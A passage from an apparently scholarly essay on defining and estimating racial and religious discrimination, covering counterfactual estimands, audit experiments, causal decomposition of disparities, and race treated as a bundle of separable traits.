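| convictions | district | 0.12 |
| nothing | district and convictions | 0.16 |

All four figures describe the same prosecutors making the same decisions.

### When one experiment can recover them all

If the file states the arrestee's race and the district, a single experiment can estimate every effect in the family. In the version with districts only, researchers write files for the four combinations of race and district and assign them to prosecutors at random. They can then combine the four average charging rates using weights that suit their question.

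The number of files of each kind affects the precision of the estimate but not what the researchers can estimate, as long as every combination they need occurs. For example, they could send out 80 files about Black arrestees in X, 20 about Black arrestees in Y, 20 about White arrestees in X and 80 about White arrestees in Y. Apart from chance variation, the raw difference between the races would be 0.12, and it would fall to zero once the researchers gave each district the same weight for both races.

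Random assignment also matters because, without it, harsh prosecutors might receive more of the files about Black arrestees. That would be confounding in the ordinary sense. Leavitt points out that critics of discrimination experiments also use "confounding" for an association between race and district within the files, which is harmless here because the researchers know about it and can remove it by reweighting. Using one word for both has made the all-else-equal comparison look like a requirement of sound inference, when it is a choice about which question to ask.

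Researchers seldom defend that choice. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles whose traits the researchers vary at random. The researchers made every value of each trait equally likely in 88 per cent of the articles, and gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their probabilities in fewer than 4 per cent.

The researcher loses this freedom when the file contains only a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, and the prosecutor has to infer the rest. Suppose every prosecutor takes DeShawn to be Black and Connor to be White. Half of them also assume that the police arrested DeShawn in district X and Connor in district Y, while the other half assume the same district for both. The name then changes the charging rate by 0.20 in the first half and by nothing in the second, or 0.10 on average. Reweighting can't turn this average into 0 or 0.12, because the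 researcher assigned only the names and doesn't know which prosecutors assumed different districts.

The file could state the district so that readers don't have to guess it. But a White arrestee may then seem out of place, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe about Brownsville.

Such an experiment can recover what Leavitt calls the natural race effect among compliers, who are the people whose perception of race the name changes in the intended direction. The researcher calculates it by the same division as for Greg and Jamal, but Leavitt shows that the calculation requires a weaker assumption than the exclusion condition. The name may also change compliers' other beliefs, but it must not change anyone else's. For example, a prosecutor who thinks Emily and Lakisha are the same race must not think Lakisha is poorer. Under this weaker assumption, the result is less definite because it averages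 over whatever other beliefs the name changed.

### Is 0.12 discrimination?

The case against calling it discrimination is that race plays no part in any of the prosecutors' decisions. They would charge the same people if a clerk deleted race from every file or if they were ordered to ignore it. They are just as likely to charge a White man arrested in X as a Black man arrested there on the same evidence.

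The 0.12 may also be no more than the ordinary disparity. If prosecutors receive real files at random, 56 per cent of Black arrestees and 44 per cent of White arrestees will face charges, and calculating that gap requires no theory of causation. Leavitt argues that the within-race effect is causal because it compares how the same prosecutor would respond to two files. That is correct, but in this example the district changes the response. Similarly, if one group's cases involved weapons more often and prosecutors took weapons seriously, this method would count the result as an effect of race.

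The argument against holding the district equal is that doing so can miss racial disadvantage. Prosecutors might charge more people in X because its residents are mostly Black. Comparing Black and White arrestees from the same district would then hide the conduct that people object to, since the few White people arrested in X suffer from the policy too. Even if no prosecutor thinks about race, housing segregation may explain why so many Black people live in X, and a harsher policy there adds to that disadvantage. Someone who believes that living in places like X is part of what being Black means in this city would say that the all-else-equal comparison leaves out much of what race is. A racial gap in charging that arises in this way could also amount to disparate impact.

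Neither number is enough to tell whether the prosecutors discriminate. It would help to know whether cases from X involve more serious offences or stronger evidence, and whether prosecutors would be as strict in a mostly White district with similar crime. If the cases are alike and prosecutors are stricter only because of the district's racial make-up, the 0.12 gap reflects discrimination, even though the all-else-equal effect is zero. If stronger evidence in X accounts for the gap, it is hard to blame the prosecutors, although the police may have to explain why the evidence differs.

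Researchers can build such judgments into the estimand by using a mixed effect. Leavitt's best example is from health care, where the US Institute of Medicine in 2002 defined racial disparities in care to exclude differences that come from patients' clinical needs and preferences. Thomas McGuire and colleagues applied this definition in 2006 by holding health status equal across racial groups while leaving their differences in income and education in place. Leavitt suggests that researchers studying police force could hold equal whether a civilian openly carries a weapon but let dress and neighbourhood vary by race, because neither justifies force. Researchers studying prosecutors could similarly hold the offence and the evidence equal and let the district vary.

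Leavitt does not say which sorting of traits is right, agrees that the choice is often a moral one, and so accepts most of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for. They still disagree about whether moral judgment enters the statistics as well. Leavitt has the better argument here, because two people who disagree about whether district should count can still agree on the four charging rates and how to calculate 0 and 0.12 from them.

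### Candidates who speak Spanish

Leavitt applies the method to an experiment from *Se Habla Español* (Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta, 2023). In October 2020, 503 Hispanic Americans each heard a short speech by a fictitious state representative. The introduction called him either Josh Martin, "who is White", or Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". He spoke entirely in English, or said two sentences in Spanish with either an American or a native accent. One actor made all three recordings, which the researchers used for both candidates. Respondents rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether they would vote for him, trusted him, liked him and would feel represented by him.

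When the candidate spoke only English, Martínez scored 0.56 and Martin 0.44. In Spanish, the gap between them disappeared.

| Candidate | Spanish with an American accent | Spanish with a native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Martin (Anglo) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Martínez (Hispanic) | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Leavitt reanalysed the two Spanish conditions with weights from real campaigns. Among candidates for the US House of Representatives who spoke Spanish in their advertisements between 2010 and 2018, 96 per cent of the Anglos had an American accent and 83 per cent of the Hispanics had a native one. With those weights, the within-race effect of being Hispanic is 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15), and the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates on the within-race definition of the effect but show no such preference on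 the all-else-equal definition.

The all-else-equal figure gives a native accent a weight of 52 per cent for both candidates, although only 4 per cent of the Anglo candidates who campaigned in Spanish had one. When two groups barely overlap, any set of weights applied to both either concentrates on the few people who resemble the other group or relies on types of people who are rare in one group.

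But the within-race figure also has a simple explanation. Respondents preferred a native Spanish accent whether the candidate was Anglo or Hispanic, and most Hispanic candidates who campaign in Spanish have one. Calling this a preference for Hispanic candidates makes sense only if the accent is part of being Hispanic.

The contrast also depends on leaving out the English condition, where the gap was 0.12 with language held equal. Weighting all three conditions equally would give an all-else-equal effect of about 0.04. The experiment therefore contains evidence of a preference for Hispanic candidates with language held equal, but only when the candidates speak English. The benefit of a native accent is also less certain. Native-accented Spanish raised ratings relative to English by 0.12 in the first study, but by 0.04 in a second study by Zárate and colleagues, which had about a thousand Hispanic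 respondents.

Respondents also reported what race they thought the candidate was, which let Leavitt estimate how that perception affected their ratings. In the English condition, the Hispanic name and label raised the share who perceived the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and perceiving him that way raised his rating by 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20). In both Spanish conditions, the effect of perception on ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

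The candidate's accent changed how respondents perceived his ethnicity. When Martin spoke Spanish like a native, 35 per cent of respondents took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8 per cent when he spoke English. When Martínez had an American accent in Spanish, 35 per cent took him to be White, compared with 6 per cent in English. Respondents had just read an explicit statement of the candidate's ethnicity, so this is good evidence that people perceive race partly through other traits.

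### Muslim job applicants in France

The same choice arises for religion. In *Identifying barriers to Muslim integration in France*, Adida, Laitin and Valfort (2010) wanted to separate the effect of being Muslim from that of being an immigrant from a particular place. Most French Muslims have roots in the Maghreb (Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), so employers who reject them may be reacting to their origin. The researchers therefore invented two applicants with the same Senegalese surname, Diouf. Khadija had worked for the charity Secours Islamique and Marie for its Catholic counterpart (National Geographic, *Fake CVs reveal discrimination against Muslims in French job market*). Both were single, 24 and equally qualified. The researchers sent 275 pairs of applications, and for every 100 positive replies to Marie, Khadija received 38, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

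Holding origin equal makes this strong evidence that religion mattered to employers. But the French debate about discrimination against Muslims is mostly about how people of North African origin are treated compared with Christians of European origin. Leavitt objects that the experiment replaced both groups with people who are not typical of them. Adida, Laitin and Valfort acknowledge in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, that Senegalese Muslims are not the "prototype" of a Muslim immigrant to France. They consider their result an underestimate because the French don't readily associate Senegalese people with Islam. They may well be right, but the experiment could not test this.

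Holding North African origin equal instead would be difficult, as Valfort (2020) explains in *Anti-Muslim discrimination in France*. The Maghreb has very few Christians of Arab descent, and many of them are recent converts, so an employer might find a Christian applicant from there implausible or wonder why she had changed her religion. American experiments that gave Muslim applicants typical English names have the opposite problem, because the Muslim applicants look like converts. As with the White arrestee in Brownsville, giving the applicants the same origin changes something else about how employers see them.

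Valfort chose Lebanon as the fictitious applicants' country of origin because the French regard its people as Arab and it has long-established Christian and Muslim communities. The applicants came from Christian or Muslim families and volunteered for either a religious or a non-religious scouting association. Employers called back 11.7 per cent of those from Muslim families and 18.4 per cent of those from Christian families. There was no gap among non-religious applicants, but religious Muslims had to send twice as many applications as religious Christians to get one callback. Among religious men with ordinary qualifications, employers called back 4.2 per cent of Muslims and 10.9 per cent of Christians.

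Even an all-else-equal comparison therefore has no single answer here, because the result depends on the level of religious practice the researcher holds constant. Valfort treats practice as a confounder, citing surveys in which Muslims attach more importance to God than Christians do. By Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's earlier argument about Catholics and Mass, practice is instead part of belonging to a religion. A comparison based on their view would include more practising Muslims than practising Christians. The gap would not necessarily be wider than 6.7 points, because employers in the experiment preferred practising Christians to non-practising ones, and giving practising Christians less weight would lower the Christian callback rate.

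## What can be learned by intervening on mediators instead?

The comparisons so far have all changed a person's race or religion, or somebody's belief about it. VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, leave the attribute unchanged and ask how much of a disparity between groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some variable that people could change, such as income or schooling. A disparity here is an observed difference in average outcome between groups, whatever its source.

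The 2014 *Epidemiology* paper uses no potential outcomes for race, because VanderWeele and Robinson see no reasonable way to imagine intervening on it. Only income or schooling is a treatment. Holland had already allowed researchers to compare the effects of a genuine treatment between racial groups, and this approach works out what those effects imply for the gap. Glymour and Glymour's *Race and Sex Are Causes* was a commentary on the paper. VanderWeele and Robinson's *Rejoinder* (2014) explains that they wanted to interpret regressions that include race causally without imagining a change of race, which is possible whether or not race is a cause.

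### Splitting a gap in two

Let R be 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the reference group. Y is the outcome, M is the mediator the analyst proposes to equalise, and c stands for covariates such as age and sex. G is a random draw from the values of M found among members of the reference group with the same c, and Y(G) is the outcome a person would have with that value of M. Causal decomposition splits the disparity as follows:

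E[Y | R = 1, c] − E[Y | R = 0, c] = {E[Y | R = 1, c] − E[Y(G) | R = 1, c]} + {E[Y(G) | R = 1, c] − E[Y | R = 0, c]}

The first pair of braces contains the reduction, the part of the gap that would disappear if the disadvantaged group had the reference group's distribution of M. The second contains the remainder. The equation is always true because it only subtracts and adds back the same quantity, the disadvantaged group's average outcome after the change. The difficulty is in estimating this average, which nobody has observed.

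In the hiring example, the disadvantaged group has a mean qualification score of 50 and a mean hiring score of 45, while the other applicants average 60 on both. Suppose each member of the group received a qualification score drawn at random from the other applicants' scores. The group's mean qualification score would rise to 60, but the employer would still deduct 5 points, so its mean hiring score would be 55. The gap of −15 therefore splits into a reduction of 45 − 55 = −10 and a remainder of 55 − 60 = −5.

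The decomposition also gives 10 and 5 points in the second version of the example, where family poverty lowered the qualifications and group membership did not, because it doesn't depend on why the group's qualifications are lower. Switching A, by contrast, changed the applicant's score by 15 points in one version and by 5 in the other, and we could not tell from the records which version was true. ("Mediator" is therefore a slightly loose word here, since the variable need not be an effect of the attribute.) Plečko and Bareinboim could likewise agree with Kusner and colleagues about how much of a gap would close if everyone had the same mix of postcodes, even though they disagree about whether race affects postcode.

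### What the analyst still has to assume

The estimate comes from the formula

E[Y(G) | R = 1, c] = Σ E[Y | R = 1, M = m, c] · P(M = m | R = 0, c),

where the sum runs over the values m of the mediator. In words, the analyst finds the average outcome of group members at each level of schooling, say, and then weights those averages by how common each level is in the reference group.

Three familiar assumptions justify this step, but they now concern the mediator instead of the attribute. Exchangeability requires that, among members of the disadvantaged group with the same c, those with more schooling and those with less would have had the same average outcome if they had all received the same amount, whatever that amount was. Consistency requires a year of schooling to mean roughly the same thing for everyone. Positivity requires every level of schooling found in the reference group to occur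 in the disadvantaged group too.

Ordinary mediation analysis, which splits the attribute's effect into direct and indirect parts, requires more assumptions than intervening on mediators does. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and White patients in Louisiana's industrial corridor, lists four conditions about confounding for this kind of analysis.

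| No unmeasured confounder of | Mediation analysis | Causal decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| attribute and outcome | needed | not needed |
| attribute and mediator | needed | not needed |
| mediator and outcome | needed | needed |
| *Also:* the attribute affects no confounder of mediator and outcome | needed | not needed, with a suitable formula |

The first two conditions seemed impossible to meet for race. A decomposition does not need them because it does not estimate the effect of race.

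The fourth condition also fails easily. The Louisiana study, which tested whether air pollution explained racial differences in COVID-19 outcomes, found no consistent mediation and acknowledged that this condition was hard to defend. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization*, a study of dementia, gives an example. A variant of the APOE gene was more common among the Black participants, and it is associated with both dementia and the inflammation marker used as the mediator. The study therefore repeated its analysis with a method that, like G, uses random draws of the mediator and does not need the fourth condition.

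The remaining assumption is still strong, since nobody assigns schooling or income at random. But researchers make the same kind of assumption about any treatment they can't randomise, and they can sometimes test it with an experiment on the mediator.

### Test scores and wages

In an ordinary regression, the coefficient on race is the gap in the outcome that remains between the groups after adjusting for the other variables. VanderWeele and Robinson point out that its causal meaning depends on whether those variables describe a person's early or later life. Under the assumptions above, adjusting only for childhood circumstances gives the gap that would remain if those circumstances were equal across the groups, while also adjusting for adult education corresponds to a different intervention.

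The economist Roland Fryer found that the gap in log wages between Black and White American men shrank by 72 per cent after he controlled for their scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which they took when young. But he had not controlled for childhood circumstances. Poverty can lower both a boy's test score and his later wages, so part of the apparent effect of test scores could have been the effect of growing up poor. In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) reanalysed the data, which follow men aged 14 to 22 in 1979. They measured childhood circumstances by the mother's education, household income and poverty, and compared four hypothetical interventions.

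| Equalised variable | Log-wage gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| test scores, among men with similar childhoods | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| childhood circumstances and test scores | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| test scores alone | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

A gap of 0.41 in log wages means that Black men earned about a third less per hour than White men of the same age. With equal test scores, the difference would have been about 13 per cent.

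The second and fourth rows look alike but describe different changes. In the second, a Black boy from a poor family gets a test score drawn from those of poor White boys, who also did badly on average. The 65 per cent is a share of the smaller gap between men with similar childhoods. Measured against the whole gap of 0.41, this intervention would remove 0.19, or about 46 per cent. In the fourth row, the same boy gets a score drawn from those of all White boys. Jackson and VanderWeele introduced this version because they thought it closer to what a reformer would want. Its formula, with X for childhood circumstances, is

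Σ P(X = x | R = 1, c) · P(M = m | R = 0, c) · E[Y | R = 1, X = x, M = m, c],

summed over x and m. The weights for test scores come from White men and the weights for childhood circumstances from Black men, so the boys' families stay as poor as they were. The analyst still adjusts for childhood poverty when estimating what a better test score is worth, but doesn't imagine removing it.

The 66 per cent figure is close to Fryer's, so as far as these three measures can show, childhood circumstances had not seriously distorted his estimate. The figure is also imprecise, because the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10 and so could be as large as 0.34 or could be zero. Jackson and VanderWeele add that they lacked other measures of family background, such as the parents' occupations.

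A rough calculation shows how much such omissions could change the estimate. Black men's scores were about one standard deviation lower than White men's, and equalising them reduces the log-wage gap by 0.27, so in the model, raising a test score by one standard deviation raises the log wage by about 0.26. Suppose half of that is due to something else, such as better-connected parents, that goes with high scores and high wages within each racial group. Equalising test scores would then remove only about 0.135, a third of the gap instead of two-thirds. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) develops a formal sensitivity analysis for decompositions and an estimation method that can handle several mediators at once.

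### Which differences may stay?

Jackson and VanderWeele's second and fourth interventions reflect different answers to the moral question of whether it is acceptable for boys from poor families to score worse. John Jackson addressed this question in 2019. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* criticises earlier work on decomposition for largely ignoring concerns about equity. Jackson calls a covariate allowable if group differences that come from it are not unfair. The analyst then has to state which covariates are allowable, both when measuring the disparity and when deciding whose mediator values to draw from.

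For example, in the invented figures below, doctors intensify treatment for 52 per cent of patients with high blood pressure in each racial group.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of White patients | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| White patients with intensified treatment | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Share of Black patients | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Black patients with intensified treatment | 70% | 25% | 52% |

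Black patients in this example are sicker, and doctors treat them less aggressively than equally sick White patients. An analyst who equalised the overall treatment rate would change nothing and conclude that treatment plays no part in the gap in blood pressure. If severity is allowable, each Black patient's treatment is instead drawn from those of White patients with equally severe hypertension, and the treatment rate among Black patients rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 per cent. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity in care supports counting severity as allowable, and Leavitt's mixed effects involve the same kind of choice.

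Insurance is different because most people would think it unfair for patients to get worse treatment because they are uninsured. The analyst should therefore not draw only from White patients with the same insurance. But insurance may confound the effect of treatment on blood pressure, since insured patients may also find it easier to afford healthy food. It therefore belongs in the model that estimates the effect of treatment, but not in the rule for choosing G. The main advantage over a single regression is that the analyst can make these two choices separately. In a single regression, an analyst who adds a variable to adjust for confounding also implicitly treats the differences it produces as acceptable.

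### When the people who benefit are not the people who get the treatment

A random draw can also destroy information about who benefits from a treatment. Yu and Elwert (2024) argue in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* that earlier decompositions missed a source of disparity for this reason. Suppose that everyone in two groups would earn $30,000 a year without college. In each group, college would raise annual income by $20,000 for half the people and do nothing for the other half. Half of each group goes to college. In group a, exactly the people who would benefit go, so the mean income is $40,000. In group b, attendance is unrelated to who would benefit, so the mean is $35,000.

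The groups have the same rate of college attendance and the same average effect of college, but there is still a $5,000 gap between them. Equalising attendance by random draws would leave the whole gap in the remainder. An analyst could easily misread that remainder as having nothing to do with college, even though the gap would disappear if nobody went to college.

Yu and Elwert separate these mechanisms. Let D be 1 for people who get the treatment, Y⁰ the outcome without it, and τ the individual effect. With a for the advantaged group and b for the disadvantaged one, the disparity E_a(Y) − E_b(Y) is the sum of four components:

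| Component | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | E_a(Y⁰) − E_b(Y⁰) | 0 |
| prevalence | E_b(τ) [E_a(D) − E_b(D)] | 0 |
| effect | E_a(D) [E_a(τ) − E_b(τ)] | 0 |
| selection | Cov_a(D, τ) − Cov_b(D, τ) | $5,000 |

The covariance in the last row is positive when the people with the most to gain are more likely to get the treatment. The four components also correspond to a sequence of interventions. The first shuffles the treatment at random within each group, which removes selection. The second gives group b the same rate of treatment as group a, and the third withdraws the treatment from everyone, leaving only the baseline gap.

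The example also shows that random equalisation can create a gap where none existed. If the people in group b who went to college were also the ones who would benefit from it, both groups would average $40,000. Replacing group b's college attendance with random draws from group a would then lower group b's mean to $35,000. An analyst can avoid this by drawing within levels of a variable that predicts the benefit, as with the severity of hypertension, but only if the records contain that variable.

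Yu and Elwert apply their method to the gap in adult income between people from richer and poorer families, and find that selection into college graduation contributes to it. They suggest that if people from poorer families make worse decisions about whether to attend college, low-cost advice could help. They don't apply the method to race in this study, but mention that it could be used to study the effect of incarceration on racial income gaps. That effect would depend partly on whether prison does the most damage to the people most likely to be sent there.

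### A remainder is not a measure of discrimination

Economists have long used a regression method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to split wage gaps into "explained" and "unexplained" parts, and they usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination. Jackson and VanderWeele show that the explained part can equal the reduction in a causal decomposition, which is the amount by which intervening on the mediators would shrink the gap, if the analyst accounts for everything that confounds the mediators. Even then, the unexplained part is only the part of the gap that this intervention would not close.

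The remainder can be larger than the effect of discrimination. In the hiring example, it would still be 5 points if the employer ignored group membership and deducted 5 points from applicants who lived far away, as long as all members of the group lived far away and nobody else did. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a racial gap left after adjustment may also reflect economic differences that researchers did not record.

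The remainder can also be zero when there is a lot of discrimination. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2014 to 2016. Assigned reviewers first gave each proposal a preliminary score, and a panel then discussed roughly half of the proposals. The panels discussed 56 per cent of proposals from White applicants and 44 per cent of those from Black applicants. Equalising the preliminary scores would leave a gap of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising any one of three other groups of factors would hardly reduce the gap: career stage, degree and the institution's funding level; the type of application; or the scientific area and the NIH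 institute responsible.

This is good evidence that little of the gap arises between the preliminary score and the decision to discuss. That is partly to be expected, because NIH uses those scores to nominate the proposals that panels will not discuss. The result also does not show whether the scores were fair. The reviewers had seen the applicants' names, institutions and selected publications, so they could have marked down Black applicants' proposals, and the decomposition would still attribute the whole gap to "scores". In the earlier interview example, a biased interview was likewise followed by an apparently even-handed decision.

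Finding out requires an experiment that changes what the reviewers perceive. Prakash and colleagues cite two, with conflicting results. In one, removing applicants' identities from proposals halved the difference between the average preliminary scores of Black and White applicants. The other swapped names on 48 otherwise identical proposals and found little or no difference. The first experiment hid more than race, including other information that could affect scores, such as whether the applicant worked in a famous laboratory. Researchers can use the decomposition to find which stage needs attention, then use experiments like these to study what happens there.

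Prakash and colleagues also had to account for interference, because a panel has time to discuss only a limited number of proposals. If one applicant's score improves, another's proposal may not be discussed. They therefore kept the share of proposals that each panel discussed at its actual level. Without that constraint, the gap could have closed in the model because panels discussed more proposals than they had time for.

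Unmeasured confounding remains possible. If reviewers and panels both respond to some aspect of a proposal's quality that isn't in the records, the analysis overstates the effect of changing a score. This concern is less serious here than in the wage study because the reviewers' scores already summarise much of that quality, but Prakash and colleagues accept that they can't test the assumption that there is no such confounding.

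### What would it take to equalise income?

The method replaces an intervention on race with one on income or schooling, which can also be vague. A family could have $10,000 more a year because the government sent it a cheque, because the mother got a better job, or because both parents took on night shifts. The children might do better in the first two cases and worse in the third. "If incomes were equal" has several versions, just as "if she had been White" did, and assuming consistency means ignoring the differences between them.

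Jackson and VanderWeele's results show how much the choice can matter. They repeated the analysis with years of education in place of test scores.

| Outcome | Reduction from equal test scores | Reduction from equal years of education |
|---|---|---|
| log wages | 66% | 27% |
| incarceration | 65% | 13% |
| self-reported health | 85% | 16% |

Test scores and years of education are both reasonable measures of "education", but an analyst would see education as the main route to equality if they used test scores and as a minor one if they used years of education. Jackson and VanderWeele suggest that this is because the racial gap was wider in test scores. The gap in years of education was small, with averages of 12.6 for Black men and 13.3 for White men.

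Test scores seem the better target, but no one can set them directly. A school could raise them by teaching mathematics well or by drilling pupils for the test, and only the first is likely to raise wages 25 years later. Jackson and VanderWeele mention two policies that might narrow the gap: more federal money for schools with many poor pupils, and an end to funding schools from local property taxes. The 66 per cent figure assumes that some policy has closed the whole gap in scores and that the new scores affect wages as much as the old ones did, so it doesn't estimate what either policy would achieve.

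Defenders have a better reply than the one available for race. Each version of "more income" is something that a government or an employer could actually do, so researchers can pick one and try it. *Rejoinder* carries the subtitle *How to Reduce Racial Disparities? Upon What to Intervene?*, and a decomposition can serve as a first search for promising targets, which trials then examine. In a trial, the effect of a programme on a disparity is

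{E[Y(1) | R = 1] − E[Y(1) | R = 0]} − {E[Y(0) | R = 1] − E[Y(0) | R = 0]},

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the programme and Y(0) the outcome without it. Both groups get the same programme, and its content is a matter of record. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* develops this kind of analysis for the RICH LIFE Project, a trial of ways to improve care for patients with hypertension. It also lets researchers decide separately which covariates to balance between racial groups, to measure the disparity fairly, and which to balance between the arms of the trial, to deal with confounding.

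Some recent decompositions use a specific, existing programme as the mediator. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* uses trial data from Odisha, India, to examine how inequalities in women's diets would have changed if social groups had taken part in the programmes at equal rates. It separates differences in participation from differences in how much participants benefited, because the two call for different remedies. If a group rarely attends, the organisers could hold meetings closer to its homes, but that won't help a group that attends and gains nothing.

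Prakash and colleagues also analysed a change NIH made in January 2025, when it stopped asking reviewers to score the investigator and the research environment from 1 to 9. Reviewers now judge only whether the two are appropriate or have gaps, which NIH hopes will weaken the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues converted the old scores into these two categories and recalculated which proposals the panels would have discussed. They didn't know how reviewers combine the separate scores into an overall one, so they tried two extreme models. In one, the change made almost no difference to the racial gap. In the other, the result depended on how strict reviewers were. The gap was widest if reviewers approved only investigators who would have scored 1 or 2, because most White applicants had such scores and many fewer Black applicants did. At the cut-offs that best matched past practice,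 the gap didn't change substantially in either model.

These results are more useful to NIH than the finding about equal scores, because they concern something NIH has done. They also depend on more assumptions, including that reviewers who no longer give a number will keep judging as they did when they gave one.

### Would equal groups still be the same groups?

The decomposition uses the wages of Black men who have high test scores now to estimate what a Black man with a high score would earn, but such men would be much more common in the world it describes. Kohler-Hausmann's objection to equalising wealth applies here too, because race might not affect wages in the same way in a society where Black and White children did equally well at school. If doing badly at school, or being expected to, is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, the intervention changes the category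 whose disadvantage it is supposed to measure.

Part of the objection does not apply to causal decomposition, which never changes R and does not require schooling to be separate from race. It needs only a rule for assigning people to groups, and some members of the disadvantaged group at each level of the mediator. Jackson and VanderWeele say that their results hold for any definition of race an investigator chooses, and that a more detailed graph could divide race into features such as skin colour and other people's perception of it. A constructivist can accept all of this, since a Black man with an excellent test score is still Black.

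The other part of the objection, about stability, does apply. The formula assumes that E[Y | R = 1, m, c], the average wage of Black men with a given score, would stay the same after the scores of all the others had changed. This assumption could fail for ordinary economic reasons. People with high scores might earn less if many more people had them. Employers who now assume that Black applicants did badly at school might drop that assumption once it was plainly false, which would raise wages even for men whose own scores hadn't changed. The first change would make the true reduction smaller than the estimate and the second would make it larger, so the objection doesn't show that decompositions exaggerate what schooling can do.

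This problem grows with the size of the change, as it did for women applying to study mathematics at Berkeley. A programme that raises the scores of a few thousand Black pupils leaves employers' beliefs and the labour market almost unchanged, so the formula should predict its effect on those pupils fairly well if there is no unmeasured confounding. The figure of 66 per cent refers to the other extreme, complete equalisation across a whole generation. Researchers could check intermediate cases by looking at places where the gap in schooling is already narrower. If Black men there earn about as much as Black men with the same scores elsewhere, after allowing for other differences between the places, the assumption has some support. If they earn much more, part of the decomposition's remainder would also shrink as schooling became more equal.

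## Can the attribute be replaced by parts or proxies that can be changed?

Equalising schooling or income does not change race itself. Some researchers instead divide the attribute into parts and vary one at a time. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, neighbourhood, diet and social status. Nobody can change the whole collection, but a researcher can often vary one element.

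In a later lecture, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), Wasow and Sen say that dividing race into elements partly solves two familiar problems. Some elements can change even if race can't, and many take effect long after conception, so fewer of a person's characteristics are post-treatment.

### Two designs, and a study of suntans

Sen and Wasow describe two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures how they respond, as résumé experiments do with names. The other compares people of the same race who differ in one element, or the same person at different times.

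Wasow and Sen's example of within-group variation is a study of suntans, *Those who tan and those who don't* (Kricheli Katz, Regev and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether darker skin makes Americans less likely to have a job. People with darker skin also differ from others in schooling and family background, so the researchers compared each person's employment in sunnier and less sunny weeks. They followed 4,020 young adults from 2000 to 2015 and matched each week's employment record to the average ultraviolet (UV) index in the person's city over the previous three weeks. Using the city's sunlight instead of the person's actual tan avoids reverse causation, since people without jobs may have more time to sunbathe.

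Sunlight darkens medium and brown skin, but very pale skin burns and very dark skin hardly changes. If employers respond to skin tone, sunlight should affect how they treat only people with medium or brown skin.

| Skin tone | Change in the odds of having a job, per unit of UV |
|---|---|
| lightest | +0.5% (not significant) |
| intermediate | −4.0% |
| darkest | +1.0% (not significant) |

For the intermediate group, each extra unit of UV lowered the probability of having a job by about 0.2 percentage points. Interviewers rated people's skin about half a step darker, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each extra unit of UV. Dividing the first figure by the second, as in the name experiments, suggests that each step darker lowers the probability of having a job by about 0.4 points. That is close to the 0.5 points that Kricheli Katz and colleagues found when they compared different people. The calculation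 is rough because interviewers rated nobody in summer.

The two groups that don't tan are a useful check, because sunny weather should affect their jobs too if it matters for a reason other than tanning. But the whole effect came from men, whose odds fell by 9 per cent per unit, while women's did not fall. Earlier research also found larger effects of skin tone for men. Alternatively, men with intermediate skin tones may do more seasonal work, which the controls for occupation and industry may not fully capture.

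Even if the result is right, it describes the effect of looking darker for a few weeks. Kricheli Katz and colleagues accept that they are not measuring the full experience of race. The records in the intermediate group are split about evenly among White, Black and Hispanic people.

Bucca's *Colorism Revisited* (2024) gives a reason to take that limit seriously. In two national surveys, people with darker skin had less education and lower income than others in their racial group. Some of that gap could come from discrimination against earlier generations, which left darker-skinned families poorer. After adjusting for family background and allowing for possible unmeasured confounders, Bucca found little or no present-day effect of skin tone among Black Americans, and suggests that they face a general penalty for being Black, whatever their shade. If so, a study of skin tone alone could find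 no effect among Black Americans even though being Black puts them at a large disadvantage.

### Is a name part of race or a sign of it?

Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain what makes something a stick in the bundle or how the sticks relate to the whole. In a résumé experiment, changing Greg to Jamal and changing Greg to Neil both change the applicant's name, but only the first helps us study race, because only the first changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race. Weinberger concludes that the name is a proxy for race, and is separate from race as a thermometer reading is separate from the weather. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), a blog post about an early version of the proposal, similarly questions whether researchers change the sticks themselves or only the conditions in which people encounter race.

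Wasow and Sen's lecture recommends using elements that are relevant to the research question, help to constitute race, correlate closely with it and can change. Correlation helps explain the choice of names, since about 90 per cent of people surnamed Washington are Black and 98 per cent of those surnamed Yoder are White. But a name can correlate closely with race without being part of it. An arbitrary badge that revealed an applicant's race would work just as well, so Weinberger seems right about cues.

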